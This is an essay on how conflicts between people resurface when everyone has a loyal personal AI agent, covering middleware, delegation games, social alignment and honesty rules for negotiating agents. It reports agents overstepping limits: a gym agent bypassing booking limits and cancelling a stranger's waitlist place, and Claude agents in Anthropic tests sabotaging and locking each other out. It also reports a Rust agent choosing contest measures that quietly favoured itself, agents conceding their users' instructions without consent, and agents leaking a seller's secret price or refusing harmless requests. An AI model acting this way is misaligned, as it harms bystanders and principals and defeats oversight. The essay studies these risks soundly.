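# When everyone has a loyal AI agent: how conflicts between people return as dealings between agents, and what rules could settle them

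## Why a personal agent for everyone looks like a way to avoid collective decisions

A personal AI agent is a program that acts for one person. It may read that person's email, book their flights, buy their groceries or claim missing points from an airline. In law and economics, the *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf someone acts, and the *agent* is whoever acts. Under the American common law of agency, both sides agree that the agent will act for the principal and under the principal's control, and the agent owes the principal loyalty. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies this law to software. A *personal agent* in the strict sense has exactly one principal and owes loyalty to nobody else.

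Getting an AI system to do what one principal wants, or *single-principal alignment*, is already hard. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. May the agent use any website? Are some methods off limits even if the user never mentioned them? How often should the agent check with the user? These questions are difficult, but one person, the user, could settle most of them.

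When an AI system has several principals, knowing what each of them wants is no longer enough to decide what it should do. Suppose a system controls the heating in a flat and has a perfect record of the residents' wishes: Ana wants 18°C, Ben wants 20 and Chloe wants 25. The average is 21. The median, 20, minimizes the total distance from their preferred temperatures. The midpoint between the extremes, 21.5, minimizes the largest distance any one of them has to accept. If Ana owns the flat and her wish counts double, the average is 20.25. Learning more about their wishes won't show which temperature is correct, because that depends on how much each person counts, which isn't a fact about what any of them wants.

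*Aggregation* means turning many people's differing wishes into one outcome that affects them all, and someone has to choose the rule for doing this. Three flatmates can discuss which rule to use, but a company that trains one assistant for a billion people chooses the rule for all of them, even if no one at the company thinks of it that way.

The obvious solution is to give Ana, Ben and Chloe each a room with its own thermostat. If the walls are thick and the boiler can heat all three rooms, nobody has to compare Ana's discomfort with Chloe's. Giving everyone a personal agent applies the same idea on a larger scale.

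### Middleware

People who worried about social media had a version of this idea before AI agents could do much. It comes from the Stanford Program on Democracy and the Internet's *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale* (November 2020). The group studied the power of Google, Facebook, Amazon, Twitter and Apple, and proposed a remedy called *middleware*. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who led the group, explained in an interview with ProMarket (2020) why he thought middleware would work better than antitrust law.

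Middleware is software that sits between a user and a platform and filters or ranks what the user sees. The platform keeps the posts, search results and accounts, while an outside company chosen by the user scores or sorts that material according to its own published approach. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) gives the examples of a service that rates the credibility of news sources and one that narrows a product search to eco-friendly goods. By then, NewsGuard already offered a browser plug-in that scored more than 6,000 news and information sources.

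On a hypothetical platform with 1,000 users, 600 want the newest posts first and 400 want the most reliable sources first. If everyone gets the same ranking, the platform needs a rule for choosing it, and a majority vote would leave 400 people with a feed they didn't want. With two middleware companies, each offering one of the rankings, all 1,000 users get what they asked for, and nobody has to weigh the preferences of the 600 against those of the 400.

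Fukuyama's case for the scheme was more about legitimacy than satisfaction. He told Stanford HAI that big private companies have "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to decide which information to amplify or suppress, and he didn't want to hand that power to some other body either. Critics feared that some middleware companies would deliberately spread false news to users who like it. Fukuyama granted that they might, but in his reply to critics in the *Journal of Democracy* he argued, on free speech grounds, that neither public nor private power could legitimately suppress that danger. This answers the question of who should rank the news, but it doesn't quite answer the critics, whose worry went beyond any one reader's feed because people who read different feeds vote in the same elections.

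A Stanford colleague who liked the idea also had practical doubts, and listed four unsolved problems in *The Future of Platform Power*: whether outsiders could process platform data on that scale, how everyone would get paid, who would pay for curating content, and what would happen to the privacy of users' friends. The privacy problem is the most revealing, because a feed consists largely of what other people have posted. A user who passes it to an outside company also passes on their friends' data, without the friends having any choice in the matter.

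Middleware would spare people a common ranking, but they might still need a common rule about who pays for the rankings. Fukuyama suggested to Stanford HAI that the government might have to make platforms share advertising revenue with middleware companies, and that a new specialised agency should regulate the field. More recently, the Foundation for American Innovation, which held a meeting on middleware with Stanford's Cyber Policy Center in April 2024, has seen a better opportunity for middleware in federated networks such as Mastodon, which are built to let separately run services work together.

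### From choosing what to see to acting

The case for personal agents is similar. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that companies should distribute superintelligence widely instead of centralising it, and should "give every person the ability to direct it". Everyone would have a very capable agent that understood their goals. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports his warning that concentrated control of such systems would leave everyone else worse off. This is close to Fukuyama's complaint about platforms, although Zuckerberg himself runs one. Matt Lane of the advocacy group Fight for the Future objected, telling Chan and Ortutay that if everyone used AI that Meta had designed, only Meta would benefit, even if the systems were fully open-source.

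Middleware changes what its user sees, but a personal agent can also act for its user. Kolt contrasts language models, which work as "copilots" and produce content on request, with agents, which work as "autopilots" and take actions towards a goal with little supervision. OpenAI's Operator, an early consumer agent released in January 2025, typed, clicked and scrolled through web pages to order groceries or reserve a restaurant table.

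An agent's actions affect other people in a way that rankings mostly don't. Two neighbours can read differently sorted feeds for years without either noticing. But if both want a restaurant's last table at eight o'clock, only one can have it, however well each agent understands its principal. The benefits that Meta's *Introducing Muse* promises from the company's own agent include selling a car for more and lowering a bill. Each involves a *counterparty*, somebody on the other side of the deal. If the agent gets $9,500 for a car that would otherwise have sold for $9,000, the extra $500 comes from the buyer, who may well have an agent too.

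### Four ideas for describing what happens when agents meet

One example can illustrate the few terms economists use for such situations. A strike has grounded an airline's flights, and Ana's agent and Ben's agent both call the help line to rebook. Each agent can place one call and wait, or place twenty calls at once and keep whichever gets through first. The duplicate calls waste the staff's time. Suppose the waits, in minutes, are as follows.

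| | Ben's agent places one call | Ben's agent places twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent places one call | Ana 10, Ben 10 | Ana 25, Ben 5 |
| Ana's agent places twenty | Ana 5, Ben 25 | Ana 20, Ben 20 |

An *externality* is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone who had no part in the decision. When Ana's agent goes from one call to twenty, Ana saves five minutes and Ben loses fifteen, whichever row or column of the table one starts from. An agent that serves only Ana has no reason to count Ben's loss.

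A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which no party can do better by changing only its own. The only one here is for each agent to make twenty calls. If Ana's agent alone went back to a single call, her wait would rise from 20 minutes to 25, and the same holds for Ben. Each agent has made the best choice for its own principal, but both principals wait twice as long as they need to.

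A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Moving from twenty calls each to one call each is a Pareto improvement, since both waits fall from 20 minutes to 10. Moving from there to the bottom left of the table is not, because Ana would be better off but the other person would be worse off.

A *mechanism* is a set of rules that fixes what each party may do and what outcome follows from each combination of choices. The airline could give every booking one place in the queue and ignore any further calls. Twenty calls would then get Ana nothing that one call wouldn't, so her agent would have no reason to make them, and both waits would come down to 10 minutes. (The airline has still had to decide who counts as one. A family of five on a single booking gets one place, and five people travelling alone get five.)

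Even before personal agents deal with anyone else, they may need a mechanism for dividing the limited computing power they run on. Zuckerberg's essay describes a "dynamic auction mechanism" for paid computing power, but the news site PPC Land noted that it doesn't specify the auction's parameters or address the case in which everyone has access but some have much more than others. An auction is a reasonable way to divide a scarce resource, but it is also a collective rule, and under it richer people can usually buy more computing power for their agents.

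### Consumer agents in late 2026

Meta launched its agent, Muse, for adults in the United States on 8 September 2026 (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, Associated Press). People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. According to Meta, Muse can open a browser, fill in forms, make purchases and negotiate for its user, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. It asks the user before it sends an email or buys something. A separate program on the same virtual machine, called the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. Most of what people need is free, and subscriptions cover heavier use.

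Instinct, a start-up about a year old, raised $1 billion in late September at a valuation of $10 billion (Dotson, 2026, *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation*). Its valuation had been $2.5 billion a month earlier, according to Huxiu's *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026), an interview in Chinese with the founder, Noah Shinn. New users still needed an invitation code at that point, yet purchases through the service were running at more than $1 billion a year, about half of them for travel. The agent has its own telephone number, email address and cloud computer, and it can read verification codes and pay with the user's bank card. Huxiu also names ByteDance, Tencent and Manus as companies with personal agents on the market.

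Shinn thinks an agent funded by advertising will end up manipulating its user, so Instinct plans to be free for users and charge businesses a commission on each transaction, roughly as Apple Pay does. This removes one conflict of interest but leaves a smaller one, because the company earns money when a sale goes through and nothing when the agent advises against it.

*I've been using an AI agent for a month* (Bhatia, 2026) describes a reviewer's daily use of an agent called Instinct. The agent contacted airlines to claim missing points, dealt with customer support, collected insurance quotes and tracked flight prices. It also emailed a company's press representative while Bhatia was still working on the wording. The email did no harm, but Bhatia then told the agent to always ask for permission.

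People have also begun to send their agents to other people's agents, though the evidence so far is anecdotal. *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?* (Hylak, 2026) reproduces two posts from September. One user had told an Instinct to ask a sister's Instinct for her Netflix code. Another had sent an Instinct to a boyfriend's Instinct to plan a surprise, and then posted what the boyfriend's agent texted him. Two jokes on social media can't show how common this is, but they involve an ordinary consumer product and people with no special skill.

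Hylak is mostly concerned about privacy. For example, a roommate's agent should be able to find out whether Hylak has bought dish soap lately, but not the most embarrassing thing Hylak has ever bought. Both purchases would be in the same order history, so permission to read it would expose both. Hylak expects that agents will need something more like social skills.

Meta has been more cautious. Each Muse runs on its own machine, which Meta describes as "contained so no one else's agent can reach it". This protects the user's data from a stranger's agent, but it won't keep agents from dealing with each other. Muse can send email, and the recipient may have an agent that reads and answers it. If the press representative in Bhatia's story had used such an agent, two agents would have corresponded without anyone arranging it and without an *agent protocol*, a technical standard for how agents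 identify themselves, exchange messages, pay or record agreements.

The claim is that if everyone has an agent loyal only to them, nobody has to decide in advance how much each person's wishes count. The conflicts between people remain, however, and they return when the agents bargain, compete for the same things or fail to coordinate.

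## Checking whether a conflict has been settled or only moved

The reason the conflicts return fits into three premises and a conclusion.

1. Each agent serves only its own principal.
2. Some outcomes affect several principals at once.
3. Some of the time, those principals want things that can't all happen.
4. In those cases, something other than loyalty decides what happens.

Suppose a clinic has two evening appointments left, and Ana, Ben and Chloe each want one. Ana would pay up to $90 to come in the evening instead of during working hours, Ben up to $60 and Chloe up to $40. The clinic doesn't charge for evening slots, so these figures only show how much each person values one. (They would be a poor guide if Chloe were much poorer than Ana.) Even though all three have perfectly loyal agents that make no mistakes, one person still goes without, and the clinic's booking rule decides who.

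| Booking rule | Who gets a slot | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value first | Ana and Ben | $150 |
| First come, first served, when Chloe's agent asks first and Ana's second | Ana and Chloe | $130 |
| Longest wait since the last appointment, when Ana was there last week | Ben and Chloe | $100 |
| Lottery | Any two, with equal chances | $127 on average |

The agents are equally loyal in every row, but the person who loses out changes, so loyalty can't determine who loses. Better agents wouldn't help either. Under first come, first served, Ben could get a slot with a faster agent, but if all three agents became faster, one would still be last.

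Now suppose Ana also asks her agent to pick a podcast for the waiting room. The agent can settle this knowing only Ana's taste, because Ben and Chloe can still listen to whatever they like, including the same episode.

### Testing the premises

Real agents don't fully live up to the first premise. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 language models as go-betweens, each talking to its principal in one channel and to a counterparty in another. In one of their examples, a car seller tells the agent to ask for $15,000 and to keep quiet about the lowest acceptable price, $12,000. The buyer asks for the lowest price, and the agent names it. Nine of the models failed in fewer than a fifth of the trials. Three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing harmless requests, such as a principal's request for a summary of their own notes. (GPT-5 was among these three, and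 newer models may do better.)

An agent like that is bad for its principal, but the clinic still has only two slots that evening. The argument assumes perfect loyalty because that is the best case for personal agents.

The second premise is easy to confirm for things like restaurant tables. Meta launched Muse in Britain on 24 November 2026, and within a week Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) described restaurants struggling with automated booking requests by phone and online, though nobody has published figures on the scale of the problem. Elsewhere, agents still make very few bookings. *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Uber counted four rides booked by outside agents in one week. So for now, an agent that takes the last table or the nearest car is usually taking it from someone who has no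 agent.

Other shared outcomes are harder to spot because each choice looks private. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of several agents that draw on the same prepaid credit for an online service. Each has good reason to use the service freely, but the credit runs out long before it renews, and every task stalls, including those of agents that used very little. An agent's choice of route also looks private, but it affects other travelers when thousands of agents choose the same one. In the experiment in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that received the same traffic warning tended to react in the same way and left room on a road that people were willing to use.

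Whether the third premise holds depends on facts that can change. Ana, Ben and Chloe have no conflict left if the clinic opens a third evening slot, or if Chloe would be just as happy with a lunchtime video call that nobody had thought to offer her. Such solutions are worth looking for before writing any rules, but they don't always exist. Three people who share one room can't have it at 18, 20 and 25°C at the same time, however much they can spend on heating.

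Something other than loyalty decides the conflict, but it doesn't have to be a rule that anybody chose. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model access to one system. They told each copy to rewrite the same program in a different language, and didn't tell it about the others. In some runs, one agent won by locking the others out. In other runs the agents agreed to stop, which happened 98% of the time with Claude Mythos 5. Agents that made peace often asked for a human to step in, since a truce doesn't determine which language the program should be in.

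Replacing the three agents with a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone concerned, can help a good deal with organisation, but the clinic would still have two slots for three patients. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that an agent with several users needs an explicit rule for conflicts between them. Without one, a model may favour whoever words their request most assertively.

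Bargaining between agents can't settle everything either, however easily they do it, because who pays depends on who holds the slot to begin with. If the clinic gives the slots to Ben and Chloe, Ana can pay Chloe for hers, but if it gives them to Ana and Ben, Ana pays nothing.

### Delegation games

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) analyze such situations mathematically in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. A *delegation game* has several principals, each with one agent, and only the agents act. Each combination of their actions produces an outcome, which has a score for how good it is for each principal and a score for how highly each agent ranks it. An agent is loyal if its ranking matches its principal's.

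In the example, two self-driving cars can each take the motorway or the beachfront road. A car scores 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beachfront. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's score by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront.

| | Car 2 takes the motorway | Car 2 takes the beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 takes the motorway | 3 and 3 | 6 and 2 |
| Car 1 takes the beachfront | 2 and 6 | 0 and 0 |

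Suppose first that both cars are loyal, so that these are also the passengers' scores. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and each passenger gets 3. With one car on each road, the average would be 4. An average of 6 would require each passenger to have the motorway to themselves, which is impossible.

The gap between 3 and 4 is a loss from failing to cooperate. Better arrangements between the cars could close it, though the passenger on the beachfront would go from 3 to 2. The gap between 4 and 6 is a loss from the conflict itself, which no arrangement can remove. At the clinic, three slots would be worth $190 in total and the best use of two is worth $150, so $40 of the loss is unavoidable. A rule that gives the slots to Ben and Chloe loses another $50.

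Sourbut and colleagues distinguish four ways a delegation game can go wrong. *Control* failures occur between a principal and their own agent, and *cooperation* failures occur between agents. Either kind can happen because the parties want different things (*alignment*) or because they aren't good enough at getting what they want (*capability*).

| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The car takes the motorway, but its passenger prefers the beachfront | The car can't work out which route is best |
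| Cooperation | Both cars want the motorway to themselves | The cars can't plan or communicate well enough to avoid a jam |

Each of the four has a measure that runs from 0 to 1.

*Individual alignment* compares a principal's scores with the agent's. Raw scores can't be compared directly, because 3, 6, 2 and 0 represent the same preferences as 13, 16, 12 and 10. The method shifts and rescales both sets to a standard form, takes the distance between them and subtracts half that distance from 1. Identical preferences give 1 and opposite preferences give 0. In the version of the formula used in the paper's experiments, a passenger who gives the beachfront 6 and the motorway 2, and treats congestion the same way the car does, has an alignment of about 0.16 with the car.

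*Individual capability* measures what an agent could score given what the others are doing. If the possible scores run from 0 to 10 and the agent could get 9, its capability is 0.9.

*Collective alignment* measures how close each agent's preferences are to those of an imaginary agent that only wants the highest total for everybody. It gives more weight to agents with stronger preferences, and equals 1 only if all the agents want the same thing. For the two cars it is about 0.35.

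*Collective capability* measures how far the agents get from the worst Nash equilibrium towards the best available outcome. The cars score 0 if they both end up on the motorway and would score 1 if they took different roads.

Sourbut and colleagues proved that whatever values three of these four measures take, the fourth can have any value from 0 to 1, depending on the game. They also proved that even if every agent is perfectly loyal and makes no mistakes, the only equilibrium can be almost as bad as possible. For example, suppose two agents each get their principal 100 if both hold back. If only one grabs, its principal gets 101 and the other's gets 0. If both grab, each principal gets 1. Grabbing is always better for the agent's own principal, so both agents grab, and each principal gets 1 instead of 100. In some games, even agents that want nearly the same things lose almost everything.

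Even agents that are loyal, skilled and fully cooperative can miss the highest total for their principals. They will reach an outcome that is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no principal could do better without another doing worse. But several outcomes can be Pareto-optimal, and which one the agents choose depends on how they weigh one principal's gains against another's. Suppose the three agents at the clinic agree to maximise the total of their scores, and Chloe's agent scores a slot at 120, three times her own figure of 40. It still ranks every outcome exactly as Chloe does, so it's perfectly loyal. Yet the agents will now give the slots to Ana and Chloe, for a total of 210 on their own scale, and the real total will be $130 instead of $150. For the agents to reach the highest real total, their scores have to be in the right proportion to one another, which loyalty doesn't ensure. The agents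 still have to settle how much each person counts, because that now depends on the units of their scores.

The main theorem puts a ceiling on how far the principals' average can fall below the best possible average:

loss ≤ M + r × [(N − E) + (1 − C) × (B − N)] + R

M is the loss from imperfect loyalty, which is larger for principals with more at stake. B is the best average the agents could reach on their own scores, N is the average in their worst equilibrium if none of them makes mistakes, and E is that average given the mistakes they do make. C is their collective capability. The factor r converts the agents' scores into the principals', and R corrects for agents that weigh people in different proportions from the principals' own scores. For the two loyal cars, M and R are 0, N and E are both 3, B is 4, C is 0 and r is 1, so the ceiling is 1, which is exactly what the passengers lose.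 The term N − E can be large, because in some games tiny mistakes take everyone from the ideal outcome to nearly the worst.

To test how welfare and these limits behave, Sourbut and colleagues generated random games with about ten outcomes each, held three of the measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth. The principals' average welfare rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordination is easy in such small games, and low collective alignment kept welfare down even when the other measures were high. The pattern persisted in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, although the ceiling on welfare became looser. They also tried to estimate the measures from samples of play, and found this much easier for alignment than for capability, because judging capability requires comparing what the agents did with what they could have done, which an observer may never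 see.

Since the payoffs were random, these experiments can't show how often real agents end up in bad equilibria. Experiments with language models come closer to real use. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites several in which groups of agents behaved badly despite safety training or shared objectives, but concedes that none of them established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. A sceptic could therefore blame the results on disloyal or badly trained agents. That objection doesn't apply to the theorems, because they assume the agents are loyal.

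### Direct and social alignment

The loyal agents are *directly aligned* but not *socially aligned*, in the terms of Korinek and Balwit's *Aligned with Whom?* (2022). An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on anyone else. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with society's broader goals, taking into account everyone the system affects.

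In one of their examples, Mark develops a recommendation system to keep people on a social network for longer. It works, but it also makes users more politically polarised. If Mark finds out and carries on, direct alignment has succeeded and social alignment has failed. If he is dismayed, direct alignment has failed too, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. So the harm alone doesn't show whether direct alignment has failed. Better technology for following instructions might help if Mark is dismayed, but it wouldn't help if he is indifferent to the harm.

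Social alignment is hard to apply. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that any method of combining people's rankings of three or more options must either violate one of a few modest conditions or let one person dictate the result. Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a *partial ordering*, in which society ranks the options where people broadly agree and leaves the rest unranked. At the clinic, everyone can agree that no slot should stay empty while somebody wants it, but they can't agree on who should miss out. A booking system could be socially aligned in this sense and still have no basis for choosing between Ben and Chloe. Korinek and Balwit leave such choices to governance.

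They also point out that harm to others isn't always a reason to step in. When one company improves its AI system and takes customers from a rival, most societies accept the rival's loss as ordinary competition. Similarly, Ana doesn't wrong Chloe by booking before her under a rule everyone knows.

Kolt goes further and argues that single-principal alignment is too narrow a goal because it ignores third parties. An agent that runs an online shop for its owner might charge some customers unfairly high prices or buy goods that do great damage to the environment. Kolt also raises the case of a buyer's agent and a seller's agent that both come from the same company. Kolt proposes building agents that promote a wider range of interests instead of being single-mindedly loyal. This has some precedent in law, since a trustee can have a duty to deal impartially with several beneficiaries.

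This might well prevent some of the harm, but it also takes away the original appeal of personal agents. If Ana's agent is supposed to take Chloe into account, someone has to decide how much Chloe's interests count, and this will often be the company that trains the agent. Kolt leaves open whose interests an agent should serve.

### When the argument fails

The argument doesn't apply to choices like Ana's podcast, where there is no shared outcome. Such choices may well make up most of what people ask their agents to do. But deciding which choices belong in this group takes care. Feeds contain other people's data, so choosing middleware for one's own feed was less private than it first seemed.

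It also fails when everyone concerned wants the same thing. If Ana and Ben want to meet for lunch and neither minds where, their agents only have to pick the same restaurant. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses *miscoordination* for agents with the same goal failing to work together, and *conflict* for agents with different goals failing to do so. Miscoordination can still do harm. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports experiments in which agents with correct information about a service could still spread themselves badly over it. But a convention or a better signal can fix this without anyone having to decide whose wishes matter more.

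However, a shared goal can hide a conflict. In *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) imagine agents working together to deliver medical aid after an earthquake. The agents act for a charity, two governments and a transport company, all of which want the aid to arrive. The charity wants it to go to those in greatest need, each government wants its own citizens served first, and the company wants to keep costs down. These priorities conflict when somebody has to decide where to send the first lorry.

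People who care about each other are also an exception. Suppose Ana has one of the evening slots and Chloe can take the other or leave it to Ben. If Chloe gives Ben's benefit a fraction *a* of the weight she gives her own, leaving the slot is worth 60*a* to her and taking it is worth 40. She will want to leave it if *a* is more than two-thirds, and a loyal agent will then leave it to Ben. Friends and family members may do this very often, provided that their agents are informed of how much they care about each other.

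Korinek and Balwit consider the extreme case of a perfect altruist who counts everyone equally. If such a person operated the system, direct and social alignment would coincide. But Korinek and Balwit write that an altruist who is wrong about what others want becomes a "dictator". If Chloe believed that the slot was worth only $30 to Ben, she would keep it in good faith, and Ben would need some way to correct her.

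### Questions for finding real collisions

Someone who designs or judges a system for personal agents can use the following questions to find the cases that need a shared rule.

1. If the agent does exactly what its principal wants, whose situation changes besides the principal's?
2. What would happen if everyone's agent did the same thing at the same moment?
3. Could all of them get what they want with another slot, another time or better information?
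4. If every agent were perfectly loyal and equally skilled, would someone still lose out?
5. What decides who loses at present (speed, money, force, chance or a rule), and did anyone choose it?
6. Do the people concerned already accept that way of deciding, as they accept ordinary competition?
7. Who has no agent present? In a simulated clinic that Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, used to study agents with a shared calendar, agents acted for urgent patients who called in. The calendar was full, so to book one of them an agent had to move a routine patient who hadn't called.

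## Setting limits on what an agent may do for the person it serves

The people an agent affects may have no agent of their own, and they may never learn what happened to them. In April 2026 a man in Melbourne asked his agent to book his gym classes. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* retells the account he gave to ABC News. The agent got around the gym's limits and booked classes months ahead. He then asked whether it could move him up the waiting list for a class. The agent cancelled the place of the person at the top of the list and told him he had gone from fourth to third. He asked it to undo the cancellation, but it couldn't.

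The only source for the story is one man, who sells AI products for a living. According to Sigmalive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, which reposts a BBC report, he has deleted his blog post about it and declined an interview. The request is worth considering even if the story is doubtful, because a person can move up a waiting list only if someone ahead of them leaves it or moves down.

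Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology, told Information Age that this was a "textbook alignment failure", since the agent went beyond what its user wanted. The user agrees that he never meant to cancel anyone's place. But suppose he had been delighted. The agent would then have been perfectly loyal, and the stranger would have lost the place just the same. So a rule that protects the stranger can't depend on what the user wanted. (The gym also needed better software, which reportedly let any customer cancel anyone else's booking.)

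Shared rules should therefore cover agents' conduct first. Before deciding who should get the last place in a class, for example, people can decide what no agent may do to get it.

### How much an agent could owe the other side

Suppose Ana is selling a car with a worn gearbox. Buyers would pay $10,000 if they believed the gearbox was sound and $8,000 if they knew it was worn, and there are enough interested buyers that Ana can get whatever the car seems to be worth. Ben's agent asks about the gearbox. How Ana's agent responds depends on what duties it has to Ben.

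| What the agent owes | What it does | Ana ends up with | Ben ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to Ana only | Says the gearbox is sound | $10,000 | $2,000 worse off |
| Loyalty, but also honesty and respect for Ben's rights | Says the gearbox is worn | $8,000 | No better or worse off |
| All of that, and some weight on Ben's interests | Also delivers the car, which costs Ana $40 and saves Ben $100 | $7,960 | $100 better off |

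An honest agent costs Ana $2,000 in this sale, the same amount the lie would have taken from Ben. She could not fairly have expected to keep that money, but the agent still serves her worse by being honest.

The last row requires a number, *w*, for how much Ana's agent values a dollar of Ben's relative to a dollar of hers. The agent will deliver the car for free if *w* is above 0.4, because delivery costs Ana $40 and is worth $100 to Ben. It won't lower the price as long as *w* is below 1, because each dollar off costs Ana a dollar and counts for less than a dollar when Ben gets it. Even if *w* were zero, the agent could offer to deliver the car for $60, which would leave Ana $20 better off and Ben $40 better off. Giving weight to other people's interests matters most when no deal is possible, as with the stranger on the waiting list, who didn't know there was anything to negotiate.

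Somebody has to choose *w*, the same difficulty Kolt's proposal faced. A rule of honesty and respect for rights mostly avoids this, because Ana's agent only has to know whether a statement is false or whether a booking belongs to someone else. But someone still had to decide that a place on a waiting list belongs to the person who holds it.

Some evidence suggests that an agent can be considerate of others at little loss to the person it serves. In September 2026, 201 Anthropic employees swapped books through agents built on Claude, the company's AI model. Half the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half to see that everyone else also got a book they liked. Colliander (2026) reports in Swedish, in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, that the ruthless agents did better, but only by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the considerate agents knowingly took books lower on their principals'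 lists so that nobody would go without, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report. These were colleagues swapping books, so the result is probably a poor guide to how much someone could gain by lying in a $10,000 sale to a stranger.

### When only some agents are honest

If agents are allowed to lie, people who never hear the lies may lose money. Suppose 100 cars are for sale, 50 with sound gearboxes and 50 with worn ones. Buyers can't check a gearbox, but they know roughly how often agents lie. They will pay the average value of the cars that agents describe as sound, so lies about worn cars lower the price of sound ones.

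| Agents selling worn cars that lie | Price of a car described as sound | What a seller gains by lying | What the owner of a sound car loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | $10,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| Half | $9,333 | $1,333 | $667 |
| All | $9,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

In the middle row, agents describe 75 cars as sound, but 25 of those are worn. The owners of those 25 cars gain about $33,000 in total, and the owners of the 50 sound cars lose about the same amount. A third of the people who buy a "sound" car get a worn one, but buyers break even on average because they pay less for any car described as sound, which shifts the cost of the lies to the honest sellers.

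Some owners of sound cars may refuse to sell at $9,333 because they would rather keep the car than take less than $9,500. Each owner who drops out leaves a larger share of worn cars among those described as sound, so the price falls again and more owners drop out. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970, also with used cars as his example. Better checking reduces what honest sellers lose because of other sellers' lies, but doesn't eliminate it. If a mechanic's report costs $150 and buyers trust it, owners of sound cars will pay for one and lose $150 each instead of $667.

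In every row, a seller with a worn car does better with an agent that lies. Some people would choose the honest agent anyway, but the others always have a reason not to, much as each passenger in the airline queue had a reason to place twenty calls. So an honesty setting that each user can switch off can't replace a shared rule.

### Lawyers as a model

Lawyers already work under a rule like the one in the middle of Ana's table. They owe their clients loyalty, confidentiality and diligent work, and the client decides whether to accept a settlement. But under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states base their own rules on, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to anyone on the other side, even if the lie would win the case. A lawyer also may not use methods whose only real purpose is to embarrass, delay or burden someone.

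Lawyers can still bargain hard under these rules. They generally don't have to volunteer facts that would help the other side. The official comments on the rules don't ordinarily treat a claim about what a client would settle for as a statement of fact, so if Ana would accept $7,500 for the car, her lawyer could say she won't go below $7,800.

Both allowances would probably work differently between agents. A person buying a car might forget to ask about the gearbox, but an agent can ask 200 questions at almost no cost. If the agents selling sound cars all answer and Ana's declines, Ben's agent can guess why. Declining to name Ana's lowest price gives away much less, because every seller has a reason to decline. (So honesty doesn't require the mistake that Li and Shi found, where an agent told the buyer the seller's lowest price because the buyer asked.)

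The comparison with lawyers also fails because lawyers are allowed to lose. When a court rules against a client, the client may be unhappy, but reasonable people don't think the lawyer should have forged a document to win. An agent trained to finish its tasks may treat another person's agent as just another obstacle.

In an August 2026 test by Anthropic, three agents had to rewrite one program in three different languages. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each Claude model, each lasting up to four hours. With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, cut off each other's access and disguised their own programs to protect them.

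Anthropic classed an episode as ending by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all of them agreed on a way to end the fight. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, two older models, most episodes ended by force or never ended. Mythos 5's episodes ended by truce 98% of the time, or in about 118 of 120.

That figure is encouraging, but it covers only how the conflicts ended. The Mythos models often locked the others out first, then reversed this and made peace. On a real system, the harm done before the truce would still matter. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better coordinated and can resort to force sooner.

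Even the truces raise a question about loyalty. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest and keep whichever version of the program performed best. The agent working in the language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. Rust won, and the other two agents gracefully gave up their users' instructions. This was much better than sabotage, but nobody had asked the losing agents' users whether they accepted the contest. Just as a lawyer needs the client's consent to settle, an agent must either concede only in ways its user has agreed to beforehand or stop and ask.

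Agents also have no equivalent of the bar. A lawyer who lies to the other side can lose their licence and a reputation built over decades. Anthropic points out in its account of the test that agents have "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". Their makers do have reputations, but it isn't clear who would have to answer for a lie. The candidates listed in Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* are the organisation that deploys the agent, the company that provides the AI, and the individual who wrote its instructions.

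Licensing is one possible substitute. Colliander reports that the book-swap researchers compared agents with American stockbrokers, who must pass an exam before they can practise and must seek the best available price for their clients. They suggested that agents might need a similar certificate and a test of whether the agent has understood its client. Those tests would protect the client, but to protect Ben, an examiner would have to put an agent in sales where a lie would earn its principal $2,000 and count how often it lied.

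### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

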